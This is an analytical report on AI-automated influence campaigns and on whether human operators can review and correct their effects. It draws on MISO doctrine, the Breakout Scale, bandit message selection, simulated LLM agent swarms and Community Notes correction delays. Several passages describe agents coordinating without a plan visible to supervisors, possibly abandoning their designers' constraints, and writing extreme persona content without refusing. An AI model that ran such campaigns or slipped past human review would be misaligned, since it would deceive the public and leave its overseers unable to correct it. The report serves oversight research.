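# Information operations at machine speed and human control of their effects

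## What is an information operation, and what would it mean to control its effects?

An information operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes, feels or does through the messages that reach it. Armies and governments ran such operations with posters, leaflets and radio long before social media existed. Software can now write the messages, choose who receives them and revise them in response to how people react, faster than any staff can read them. The people who launch an operation may still decide what it publishes, but whether they also control its effects on the audience is a separate and harder question.

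On 21 May 2016 the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation in St Petersburg that posed as Americans online, covertly set up two opposing rallies in Houston, one against an Islamic cultural centre and the other against the protesters. Nimmo (2020) recounts in *The Breakout Scale* that the IRA's Facebook invitation to the first rally told people to feel free to bring their firearms. The IRA's wider effort to stir up American politics was an information operation. The posts that called people to one of the rallies made up an influence campaign, which is a series of messages with one aim. Anyone can run one, including a shoe company or a political party. The IRA was the operator, the person or organisation that launches a campaign and is responsible for it.

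The US armed forces conduct operations of this kind against foreign audiences under the name military information support operations, or MISO. A team that sent messages to the residents of a foreign city to keep them away from a rally would be doing MISO. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Military Information Support Operations Workforce* (2024) says the purpose is to influence the beliefs and actions of a target population. These operations were called psychological operations (PSYOP) until 2010, and the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored that name in December 2025 without changing the meaning. Statutes and most of the literature still use MISO, so this report does too.

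The US military's definition of "information operation" has changed over time. In 1998 US doctrine defined it as action against an adversary's information and information systems, which Lawfare's *Doctrinal Confusion and Cultural Dysfunction in the Pentagon* finds remarkably close to what the Pentagon now means by cyberspace operations. By 2012 the definition emphasized the adversary's decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the military now prefers "operations in the information environment" and plans to drop the older term from its dictionary. Nimmo reserves "influence operation" for efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity. A broader definition that also includes fully overt activity suits the question of control better, because an openly attributed message can have unintended effects as harmful as those of a covert one.

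### What automation speeds up

Automation speeds up three activities: generating messages, choosing audiences, and adjusting both to the response. All three appear in Cyber Fortress, a training exercise in Virginia that runs on an imitation internet with its own news sites and social networks. CSIAC's *Artificial Intelligence as a Force Multiplier in U.S. Military Information Campaigns*, an article from a US defence information centre, describes how the attacking team used AI to write in several languages, with idioms fitted to particular ethnic communities, and to pick the platforms where each message would do the most damage. The software also monitored reactions and could amplify a narrative that caught on or rework one that didn't. Because the internet was an imitation, the exercise shows only that the three activities can run together as one process, not whether real Virginians would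 have believed the messages.

An AI agent could in principle carry out that whole process alone. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without needing a prompt for each one.

Soldiers already had a way of thinking about such a process, from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. His briefings, published two decades after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), treat conflict as a contest between cycles of observation, orientation, decision and action, usually called OODA loops. A pilot sees the other aircraft, works out what its position means, chooses a manoeuvre and flies it. Then he looks again, because the situation has changed, partly because of what he did.

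A shorter cycle is valuable for its effect on the opponent. One of Boyd's charts, reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), advises operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better, getting inside their cycle. Price (2023) explains that the slower opponent must keep observing, orienting and deciding afresh, so he reacts while the faster side sets the course of events. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* summarises the theory's extreme case, in which disorientation and panic paralyse the opponent. The idea also spread to information work. US doctrine of 2006, as quoted by Lawfare, described the information environment as the place where "humans and automated systems observe, orient, decide, and act upon information".

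In an influence campaign, the cycle would have the system collect reactions, infer what they mean, choose the next message and audience, and publish. The cycle fits such a campaign badly in two ways. A pilot can see whether his turn worked, whereas a campaign's operators see clicks and comments within seconds but may never learn whether anyone's mind changed. And a system fast enough to outpace a rival can also outpace the operator's own staff, once it publishes more than their review capacity, which is the number of messages the available people can judge properly in a given time. Boyd argues in his briefing that the side that survives is the one that can *handle* the quickest rate of change, which demands more than producing rapid change.

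### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for the human role comes from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robots by how much people take part in their actions. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human-out-of-the-loop weapon, people are "altogether absent from the process", as *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) later put it.

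Applied to messages, human-in-the-loop means that nothing goes out until a person approves it. Human-on-the-loop means that the system publishes by itself while a person watches and can halt it. Human-out-of-the-loop means that nobody approves the messages or watches the system to halt it. DiNapoli acknowledges that these phrases are appealing because they simply describe how people relate to increasingly automated processes, and that finding a place for a human in or on the loop is reassuring.

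Having a human in the loop is less reassuring for messages than for weapons. Someone who authorises a strike more or less authorises the explosion, but once someone authorises a post's publication, its effects depend on the readers, how the platform ranks it and who passes it along. Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's position in relation to the machine and leave out the audience, where the effect happens.

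### Control of output and control of effects

Control of output is the power to decide what a campaign publishes, where and when. Control of effects is power over what audiences then believe and do. It consists of the abilities to foresee an effect before publication, to notice it in time to act, and to stop or reverse it.

The IRA had complete control of its output in Houston, where it chose the wording, the date and the two sides, but it did not control the effects. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, few of them armed, and an estimated 60 people turned out against them. Nobody was hurt, and the only reported arrest was of a woman who failed to get out of the way of a police car. Nimmo admits that he first assumed the operation had succeeded and later thought that assumption questionable at best, since outsiders do not know what the operators wanted. The same posts might have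 led to a shooting, and it is hard to see how anyone 5,500 miles away could have predicted the outcome.

Noticing an operation's effects takes information that a campaign may not collect. In Houston a local reporter could count the people who turned up, but an operation that aims to create a mood, such as distrust of an election, has no effect as easy to count.

Stopping or reversing an effect is harder again. In March 2017, just after a terrorist attack in London, an IRA account called @SouthLoneStar posted an anti-Muslim tweet that some of Britain's biggest tabloids featured. The IRA could then delete the tweet, but not the newspaper coverage. Similarly, an operator who regretted a message could halt further output, but every copy, quotation and memory of the message would remain. The correction delay is the time from a harmful message's first appearance until it stops spreading, and much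 of it is outside the operator's control. Wanless (2020) makes a similar observation in *On Disinformation* about campaigns that investigators have already exposed, whose effects are hard to measure "and harder still to counteract". Operators have some advantages over investigators, since they know their own aim and own their accounts, but neither advantage lets them undo a message's effect on someone who has already read it.

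### Performance, effectiveness and the Breakout Scale

Armed forces distinguish measures of performance, which record what the operator did (such as how many posts it published), from measures of effectiveness, which give evidence that the audience's beliefs or behaviour changed. Nimmo notes that the US Army's manual on information operations devotes nine pages to assessing impact and emphasises measurable changes in behaviour. Former IRA employees said their managers focused instead on posts and comments per day on the production side, and likes and retweets on the consumption side.

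Likes and retweets fall between the two kinds. They record something the audience did, but they are a proxy measure, a quickly available figure used in place of the intended effect. The best-known figure of this kind is the report that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen IRA content between January 2015 and August 2017. Nimmo points out that it left out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube, did not account for amplification by fake accounts, and did not show how often each person had been exposed. He concludes that it confirms the operation was big but cannot measure meaningful impact. The traditional remedy is to poll the audience before, during and after a campaign, which takes time and money. Software that analyses the sentiment of comments is quicker, but it misses everyone who saw a post and did not comment.

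Nimmo proposed tracking how far an operation's content travels instead of trying to measure changes of opinion while the operation is running. He calls it a breakout when real users carry a message from the community where the operator planted it into a new one. The Breakout Scale sorts operations into six categories on that basis.

| Category | How far the content has gone | An example from Nimmo |
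|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | In 2017 a Polish network posted 15,000 tweets within minutes to discredit protesters; traffic fell back to zero within a couple of hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese-government network, ran hundreds of accounts and channels on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter; all the reactions came from inside the network |
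| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" and QAnon conspiracy theories before mainstream media covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two IRA accounts in an article in January 2017 |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters repeated the false claim that Syria's White Helmets rescue group was fake |
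| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Emails that Russian military intelligence stole from the Democratic National Committee led its chair to resign in 2016 |

An operation can move up the scale and later fall back down. The IRA reached Category Six in 2016, but by October 2019 it was working almost entirely on Instagram, with limited breakout.

The Houston rallies also count as Category Six because the organisers advised people to bring guns, yet perhaps seventy people turned up. A high category is therefore a warning about reach and danger, but weak evidence that many people changed their minds. Nimmo states explicitly that a politician may repeat an operation's message in a debate and see it rejected, and that any impact may differ from the one the operator wanted. For the question of control, the scale is useful mainly for noticing that a message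 has spread beyond the place where it was planted.

The Breakout Scale can also miss some effects. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a service that used its Claude models to run fake personas and promote political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic said that such operations called for new ways of evaluating relationship building and community integration alongside the scale. A persona that won the trust of a dozen members of a local forum would stay in Category One, whatever those members came to believe.

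### "Machine speed" before language models

People were discussing much of this before software could write convincing prose on any subject. In May 2018 Christopher Telley, a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, published a blog post, *Influence at Machine Speed* (Telley, 2018), that described AI-run propaganda as a more pressing strategic threat than killer robots. His longer paper that October, *The Influence Machine* (Telley, 2018), described a hypothetical system that combined algorithmic content generation, personalised targeting, and "firehose" dissemination, a flood of messages through many channels at once. To show the scale already possible, he compared the roughly 300 tweets a day from *The New York Times* with the Internet Research Agency's 25,000.

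Telley contrasted information operations with physical weapons. A drone is limited by its range, weight and supply line, while a message that people pass on has no such limits, and each new reader can spread it to another network. NSI's *The Influence Machine* (2018), the slides from a talk he gave that August, credits systems that spread such messages with "exponential potential" and drones with only linear gains. That is an overstatement, because viral growth is possible but rare. Spamouflage Dragon posted in volume from many accounts and reached almost nobody, and the Polish network's 15,000 tweets stopped spreading the same day. Telley also took the street protests that Russian accounts had set off as proof that the method works, but the small turnout in Houston should temper that conclusion.

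His predictions were partly right. He expected machine-made content to become more common and harder to tell from the real thing, and it has, but he did not foresee how. He thought no breakthrough was necessary and pointed to programs that turned sports scores and share prices into readable reports. The large language models that now do the writing came later. He was right that commerce would drive the technology, because attention can be sold for profit. The service that Anthropic disrupted, for example, had clients. By 2026, states had also used campaigns run largely by AI.

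Telley's central forecast was that future systems would "individually monitor and affect tens of thousands of people at once". Ordinary software can now monitor people and address them individually, but whether it affects them is harder to establish. Telley expected online feedback, perhaps even a user's facial expressions, to supply measures of effectiveness, which had always been the hardest part of the work. Online feedback has supplied a great many proxy measures, but researchers are still proposing frameworks for finding out what an operation did to people.

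The paper contains little about control by the operator. Telley complained that no single organisation coordinated the American response, let alone supervised any influence machines America might build, but he wanted the United States to publish truthful material faster than its opponents could lie. He also cited British Army studies of Russian propaganda, which indicated that responses to misinformation took hours or days, by which time contradicting it was almost completely ineffective. He meant this as a warning to defenders, but an operator whose own system has published something false or inflammatory faces the same delay.

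Finally, he suggested that if Wall Street could trust AI with tens of billions of dollars in trades, the military might let a computer manage a few social media accounts. The comparison is imperfect because a trading firm can usually see within the day how much a bad trade lost, while the manager of a social media account sees how many people clicked but not how the posts affected them.

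## How does an automated influence campaign work?

An influence campaign runs in a cycle of six stages. The operator sets a goal, studies the audience, writes several versions of a message, publishes them, measures the response and adjusts the next round. People once did the work at every stage, but software can now do nearly all of it apart from choosing the goal.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle more finely, simulating campaigns in ten phases. In one phase, called absorption, the campaign's accounts no longer drive the conversation, but audience members still come across the material already in circulation. An operator at that point has nothing left to approve, though the effects may still be growing.

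### The six stages

A city health department that wanted more residents over 65 to get a flu vaccination would once have given that goal to a communications team, which turned it into themes after some argument about what older residents cared about. Software needs the goal in writing, and to adjust the campaign by itself it also needs a number to increase, such as clicks on a booking page. In the IO Factory simulation, the researchers supplied targets such as lower trust in public institutions, and a language model turned each target into candidate narratives with a core message, emotional hooks and keywords.

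Campaigns used to learn about their audiences through surveys, focus groups and staff who knew the neighbourhoods. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes software that maps social networks, identifies communities and their beliefs, and tailors appeals to each community. The software relies on what people do online, so it misses residents who never post but whom a survey could have reached.

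Before language models, a copywriter might have produced three or four posters in a week. The automated accounts of earlier campaigns were faster. Olejnik and colleagues describe them as repetitive, brittle and poor at conversation, while human operators were more plausible but slow and expensive. A language model can write a separate version of a message for every district and language in minutes, and answer the people who reply.

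Campaign staff used to publish posts by hand or load them into a scheduler. AI agents can now decide from moment to moment whether to post, reply, share or stay silent. In IO Factory, a language model proposes one action at a time, and ordinary code checks the proposal against fixed permissions before anything appears. This check can stop an account from posting in the wrong phase of a campaign, but it cannot assess how a post will affect its readers.

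The health department would have counted leaflets and polled residents to measure the response. Software logs clicks, shares and replies within seconds, but these are proxy measures, and a click on the booking page doesn't show that the person was vaccinated. The team used to meet to compare results and change next month's poster, whereas software can adjust the campaign after every response.

### How an algorithm picks the winning message

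One simple method of automatic adjustment is the epsilon-greedy algorithm, one of a family called bandit algorithms after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide his coins between trying them all and playing the best one so far. In a campaign, each message corresponds to a machine, each showing to a coin and each click to a payout.

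Epsilon (ε) is the share of showings that the operator sets aside for experiments. The software tallies showings and clicks for each message, and the message with the highest click rate is the current leader. Each time, the software shows the leader with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks any message at random, including the leader. It then adds the showing and any click to the tally.

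Suppose the health department has two messages and sets ε at 10%. The leading message gets 90% of showings plus half of the random 10%, for a total of 95%, and the other message gets 5%. With K messages, the leading message's share is 1 − ε + ε/K, so with ten messages it would get 91% and each of the others would get 1%.

Message A asks residents to protect their grandchildren, and message B points out that the vaccine is free at the pharmacy. Over the long run, 2% of people would click on A and 4% on B, but nobody knows this yet. The department tries each message on 100 people, and A gets more clicks by chance. For simplicity, we assume that after this trial each message gets clicks at exactly its long-run rate, and that the software rechecks which message has the higher click rate only after every 1,000 showings.

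| | Showings of A | Clicks on A | Showings of B | Clicks on B | Leader on the running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 100 | 3 | 100 | 2 | A (3.0% against 2.0%) |
| Round 1 | 950 | 19 | 50 | 2 | B (2.7% against 2.1%) |
| Round 2 | 50 | 1 | 950 | 38 | B (3.8% against 2.1%) |

Staff at the department wrote two messages, decided that clicks would count as success and set ε at 10%, but no person chose B. The software selected it from the click rates, on thin evidence. If one fewer person had clicked on B in round 1, its rate would have been 2.0%, and A would have kept 95% of the next thousand showings. Random showings eventually correct such accidents, but a short campaign may end first.

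The algorithm also never drops a message. Over a million showings, the losing message would still appear about 50,000 times, however many people it annoyed, unless somebody removed it. If a message annoyed people into clicking, the software would show it more often.

A language model can also replace the weaker message with a new variation on the stronger one after each round. The department's staff approved A and B, but after twenty rounds the leading message could be one that no employee had written, read or picked.

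Schroeder and colleagues expect campaigns to work this way on a huge scale. They write that groups of AI agents may run "millions of micro-A/B tests", each comparing two versions of a message on different people, and spread the winners at machine speed if they get sufficient signals. That condition is hard to meet. By the usual statistical conventions, telling a 2% click rate from a 4% one takes about 1,100 showings of each message, so a million such tests would need more than two billion showings. Smaller differences would need far more. The size of the audience therefore limits how much a campaign can test, even if software can write unlimited variants.

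### Three levels of automation

An operator can choose how much of the cycle to hand over. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) distinguishes three ways of using a language model in a campaign.

| Level | What people do | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Direct all the writing | Helps with drafts |
| Semi-automated | Set the strategy and review what the model writes | Writes within fixed limits |
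| Fully automated | Hand over the running of the campaign | Writes, replies and adapts in a continuous loop, with feedback to improve the results |

Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, also expected practice to move towards the third level. In 2025 he judged that people still approved content while bots carried out scripts. He thought a semi-autonomous stage would come next, in which people would choose whom to engage and which tactics to use, while agents would react to trends and hashtags on their own. He expected full autonomy to follow in the medium term, with systems that keep refining the narratives and personas that do best.

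These levels describe how much of the work the software does, not whether anyone can stop it, so a fully automated campaign may be either human-on-the-loop or human-out-of-the-loop.

Olejnik then tested whether language models could do the writing without people. He took four small models that can run on consumer hardware and gave them eight personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter. The models replied to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each thread and persona, every model wrote one direct reply to the original post and one rebuttal of the comment that the poster had found most convincing. A language model rated all 11,520 replies, with no human raters.

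The models stayed in character. Their median scores for matching the persona's style, tone and political stance ranged from 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and the judge found no refusals. The choice of persona affected the scores more than the choice of model did. The models were worse at following simpler instructions. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, but only 3% to 25% of direct replies, depending on the model, came within 20% of that length.

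For an operator, the most important result is that the far-left and far-right personas were extreme more often when arguing. The judge classed 42% to 64% of their direct replies as extreme, depending on the model, and 69% to 85% of their rebuttals, even though the persona descriptions were identical in both settings. An operator who approved a persona after reading a sample of direct replies would have underestimated how extreme it became once a stranger disagreed with it.

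Olejnik concludes that fully automated influence operations are technically feasible today. His experiment supports a narrower claim, since it covered writing and scoring replies but not publishing them, measuring the response or adjusting to it. One of the four models that wrote the replies also scored them, and he did not measure whether any reply would persuade anyone.

### Many agents with one goal

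Persuading a forum one reply at a time is slow, and Schroeder and colleagues worry more about agents working together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. In their definition, the agents also adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms.

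They contrast this with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human staff, which AI could overcome. But if most of the content reached the same small group, producing more of it would not by itself have reached anyone new. The case for swarms therefore depends more on whether agents can gain acceptance in communities that earlier accounts never reached.

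The most direct harm they fear is false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent voices could shift opinion without a good argument. Other harms they describe include coordinated harassment that drives people out of public life, and large volumes of text that later language models would be trained on. They say all of these claims are conditional on how platforms rank and reward content. Olejnik points out that the paper presents a conceptual model of the risk and contains no measurements.

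They also warn that agents that organise themselves loosely might develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their designers gave them. The operator would then have lost control of the output as well as the effects.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how little instruction agents need to coordinate. The researchers put 50 agents, all running the same language model, on a simulated social network modelled on X. Ten were campaign agents, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 sympathised with the campaign's views.

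The researchers compared three arrangements, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the campaign agents had only the common goal. In the second, their instructions also named their teammates. In the third, they met every five rounds in a private channel to review how their posts had done and propose ideas. A separate agent then combined the ideas into five strategies for the whole group.

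| Measure (average) | Common goal only | Teammates named | Group decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another's posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity between campaign agents' posts (ordinary agents: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
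| Diversity of the ordinary agents who responded | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Naming the teammates made the group more cohesive by about as much as regular meetings did. Orlando and colleagues take this to mean that coordination doesn't need explicit planning or central leadership. They write in the main text that the agents had no coordination guidelines, but their appendix describes the second prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the increase may come from the agents following instructions.

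In the first column, 82% of the campaign agents' re-shares were of teammates' posts, even before anyone had told the agents who their teammates were. The figure would have been about 18% if they had re-shared posts from the other 49 accounts at random. Perhaps the private hashtag made allies easy to recognise. A supervisor who asked to see the plan for this campaign would have found only a sentence or two stating the goal.

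Better coordination also brought more re-shares from the ordinary agents, but not a more varied audience. And those ordinary agents were themselves software.

### A simulated campaign and its simulated effects

IO Factory also gives its simulated audience opinions that can change. Its main experiments have 10,000 simulated civilians, 1,000 campaign accounts and a manager agent that never posts but assesses progress and guides the campaign accounts. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other tried to lower trust in public institutions. Olejnik and colleagues ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a baseline run that had the same civilians and rules but no campaign.

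Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 on each subject. When a civilian comes across a relevant post, a language model rates how persuasive the post is, which way it points and how confident the rating is. The score then changes by a fixed rule:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × discount for repetition × rate for the subject × direction × confidence of the rating

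The campaign's effect, called directional lift, is the average change in the campaign run minus the average change in the baseline run, counted as positive when the difference is in the campaign's intended direction. For example, if support for eating insects rose by 0.20 with the campaign and by 0.07 without it, the lift would be 0.13.

The actual lifts were 0.132 for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. All three were statistically significant, which shows that the simulator produces the shift reliably from run to run. Their sizes are weak evidence of how much real people's opinions would change, because the researchers assumed the rule that turns a post into a change of opinion. They state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

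The simulation is more useful for showing that the available measures are only loosely related. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects moved by almost the same amount, yet civilians wrote about Russia roughly three times as often. An operator who judged the two messages by how much people talked about them would have called the Russia message a success and the insect message a failure. The campaign against public institutions aimed only to change the direction of opinion, but it also pushed civilians' opinions further apart, raising the measure of spread from 3.9 in the baseline runs to 4.7.

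The manager in IO Factory receives progress summaries that include changes in the civilians' scores, so it can adjust the campaign according to what its audience believes. A real system would have to guess those beliefs from clicks and replies.

### What simulations cannot show about real audiences

These studies provide direct evidence about how AI agents coordinate, since a real campaign could use the same software as the ten agents in the simulated network. Their evidence about how people respond is indirect, because the users who adopt a hashtag are also simulated. Those results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated users behave like real people.

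Researchers have rarely checked that resemblance well. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed social simulations built on language models and found that many were validated only by whether the agents seemed believable. Even the most rigorous checks did not show that a simulation's output was accurate enough for its purpose. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) calls this a validation crisis.

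Language models can also repeat their training data. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a model may reproduce historical events when it is supposed to generate new behaviour. This matters for Orlando and colleagues' study, whose ordinary users came from a heavily documented election. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) similarly cautions that the shared conventions that emerge in groups of language models may come from the training text rather than from any real social process.

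Simulated crowds also tend to be too uniform. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that assessed variation found less of it among simulated people than among real ones. A simulation with this flaw might still estimate the average opinion correctly, but it would miss rare reactions. In Houston the danger was that one or two readers might take the advice about firearms seriously, and a crowd of similar, moderate agents is unlikely to show that reaction.

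Small details of how a simulation is set up can affect its results more than the subject being studied. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. When the researchers wrote the persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, cooperation between agents running GPT-5.2 fell by 76 percentage points. The same kind of formatting change made a difference of about 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2.

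Two of that paper's researchers had also worked on the coordination study, which used a single model and three runs per arrangement. Ye and colleagues would still accept fairly modest checks when simulations are used to suggest hypotheses. They want the strictest checks when someone uses a simulation to predict how a message or policy will affect the public. An operator who rehearsed a campaign on artificial readers before sending it to real ones would be making that kind of prediction.

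## When does a campaign move faster than people can review and correct it?

A campaign moves too fast to review when it produces more messages than its operator can review, and too fast to correct when a harmful message reaches most of its audience before anyone stops it. In *Mechanized Propaganda*, an essay for US defence practitioners, Brad N. (2026) argues that automated propaganda will "compress the time available for human deliberation".

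### Reading 20,000 messages a day

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 automated accounts that each post 20 times a day, for a total of 20,000 messages. At 30 seconds per message, one person would need about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, to read a single day's output. Thirty seconds is too short to check a factual claim. At five minutes per message, the same output would take 208 shifts.

Now suppose the operator has ten reviewers. Each reads 960 messages in a shift, so together they clear 9,600 a day and leave 10,400 unread. After a week the backlog is 72,800 messages, and a new message would wait more than seven days for a reader. The backlog keeps growing by 10,400 a day unless the operator hires more reviewers or publishes less.

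Having just enough reviewers doesn't solve the problem either, because messages arrive unevenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reading times that vary, the average wait is

average reading time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity that incoming messages use up. At 50% of capacity the average wait is 30 seconds, at 90% it is four and a half minutes, and at 99% it is nearly 50 minutes. At 100% the queue has no stable length and grows without limit. A campaign that reacts to the news will also produce most on the days when something important has happened, so an operator who staffs for an average day will fall behind on exactly those days.

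When a human in the loop must approve each message before it is published, a review backlog slows the campaign to the reviewers' pace. With a human on the loop, messages are published without waiting for approval, so during a backlog the audience sees them before the reviewers do.

Reviewers could read the newest messages first. This keeps the wait short for the messages they do read, but if the overload is permanent, they will never get to the rest. Community Notes, a programme on X, uses this kind of queue. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme, describes an AI system called the Community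 Writer that drafts notes. It takes the latest posts first and gives priority to those that many users have asked about.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all notes proposed on X, but people still had to rate them. A note needs about ten ratings before X will display it, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) conclude in *Community Notes Across Platforms* that AI note writers have shifted the main bottleneck from writing to evaluation. An operator with automated writers and human approvers would probably face the same bottleneck, although it could pay its reviewers.

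### What a random sample misses

An operator who can't read every message could check a random sample. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer reads 500. The chance that all 500 are harmless is about 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰), so the reviewer would usually find nothing, even on a day when the campaign published about 20,000 messages and about 20 were harmful.

A sample of about 3,000 messages would give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful message. Reading the sample would take more than three shifts, and most of the other harmful messages would still go unnoticed. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, the reviewers would have to read 99.7% of the day's output. These figures generously assume that a reviewer recognises every harmful message on sight.

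Random samples are better for detecting changes in a campaign as a whole. If the share of false posts rose from about 2% to 5%, a few hundred posts from before and after would usually be enough to reveal it. An operator can therefore use sampling to detect that something has gone wrong with the system, but not to guarantee that any particular message is safe.

Software can improve on random choice by picking out the messages that most need a human reader. The Community Writer filters posts by predicting which will end up with a helpful note. In the largest stream of posts it processes, about 24,000 a day, the filter kept 17.1%. Miller and colleagues report that the stream contained 73.4% of the posts on X that received a helpful note written by a person before filtering, and 55.8% after. The filter therefore kept about three-quarters of these posts in the stream, whereas a random sample of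 the same size would have kept about 17%.

An operator could use a similar filter to decide what its reviewers read, but the remaining quarter would get past it. The filter is also trained on posts that people have already judged, so it may be weakest on a new kind of harm. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the US Capitol riot of January 2021, suggests instead having software predict which few posts will go viral, so that people can review them before they spread. That would limit the damage from popular messages but do little about a threatening reply that only one person reads.

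### Noticing, deciding and acting

After a harmful message goes out, someone has to notice it, decide what to do and act, and each step adds to the correction delay.

The imaginary campaign publishes about 833 messages an hour. Suppose a false claim in its shared instructions appears in every message, and each message gets 200 views. If people take four hours to notice the error, an hour and a half to decide what to do and half an hour to act, the campaign will have published 5,000 faulty messages, with about a million views. Each hour saved would prevent about 167,000 views. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, the same six hours would produce five harmful messages and about 1,000 views. A mistake in the shared instructions therefore does far more harm than an isolated bad post, though it is also easier to find, because any sample would include it.

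Noticing a problem may be the slowest step in correcting it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the publication and removal dates of about half a million items that five platforms took down as illegal in the European Union in 2024. It estimated an average delay of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube, where most of the cases concerned copyright. Yet most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. The researchers infer that much of the delay comes before anyone has detected or flagged the content. The platforms reported these dates themselves, and the study covered only content removed as illegal, though other content can also do harm. Operators should be able to notice their own mistakes sooner because they know what they have published, but only if someone is checking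 for them.

Deciding can also take hours. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 community notes on health posts. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and voting took another 7.2 hours. In 87.9% of cases, a note never got enough votes for a verdict. According to *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, professional fact-checkers can need several hours or days to check a claim thoroughly. An operator could decide faster because it doesn't need agreement among strangers, but checking a disputed claim would still take time.

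Acting is usually the fastest step, because the operator's software can delete a post in seconds.

### How late corrections arrive

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the harm caused by slow correction. The researchers tracked reposts of 237,677 posts on X minute by minute for 36 hours after publication. They matched posts that got a visible note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposting changed once the note appeared.

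Once readers could see the notes, further reposts fell by 62% on average. But half of a typical post's reposts came within about six hours, and the median note took 18.1 hours to appear, so notes reduced total reposts over the 36 hours by only 15.3%. The researchers estimate that the reduction would have been 53.1% if every note had appeared two hours after its post, and that notes that appeared after more than 24 hours would have made no statistically significant difference.

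Other studies of Community Notes report similar delays. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that a post's first helpful note took a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7 hours, so a minority of notes arrived extremely late. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by the time its note appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared.

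Automation has since made note writing faster. X admitted the first AI note writer to the programme in September 2025, and Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86%. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, and neither note was withdrawn, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. Delays may therefore be shorter now than those Chuai and colleagues measured up to June 2024.

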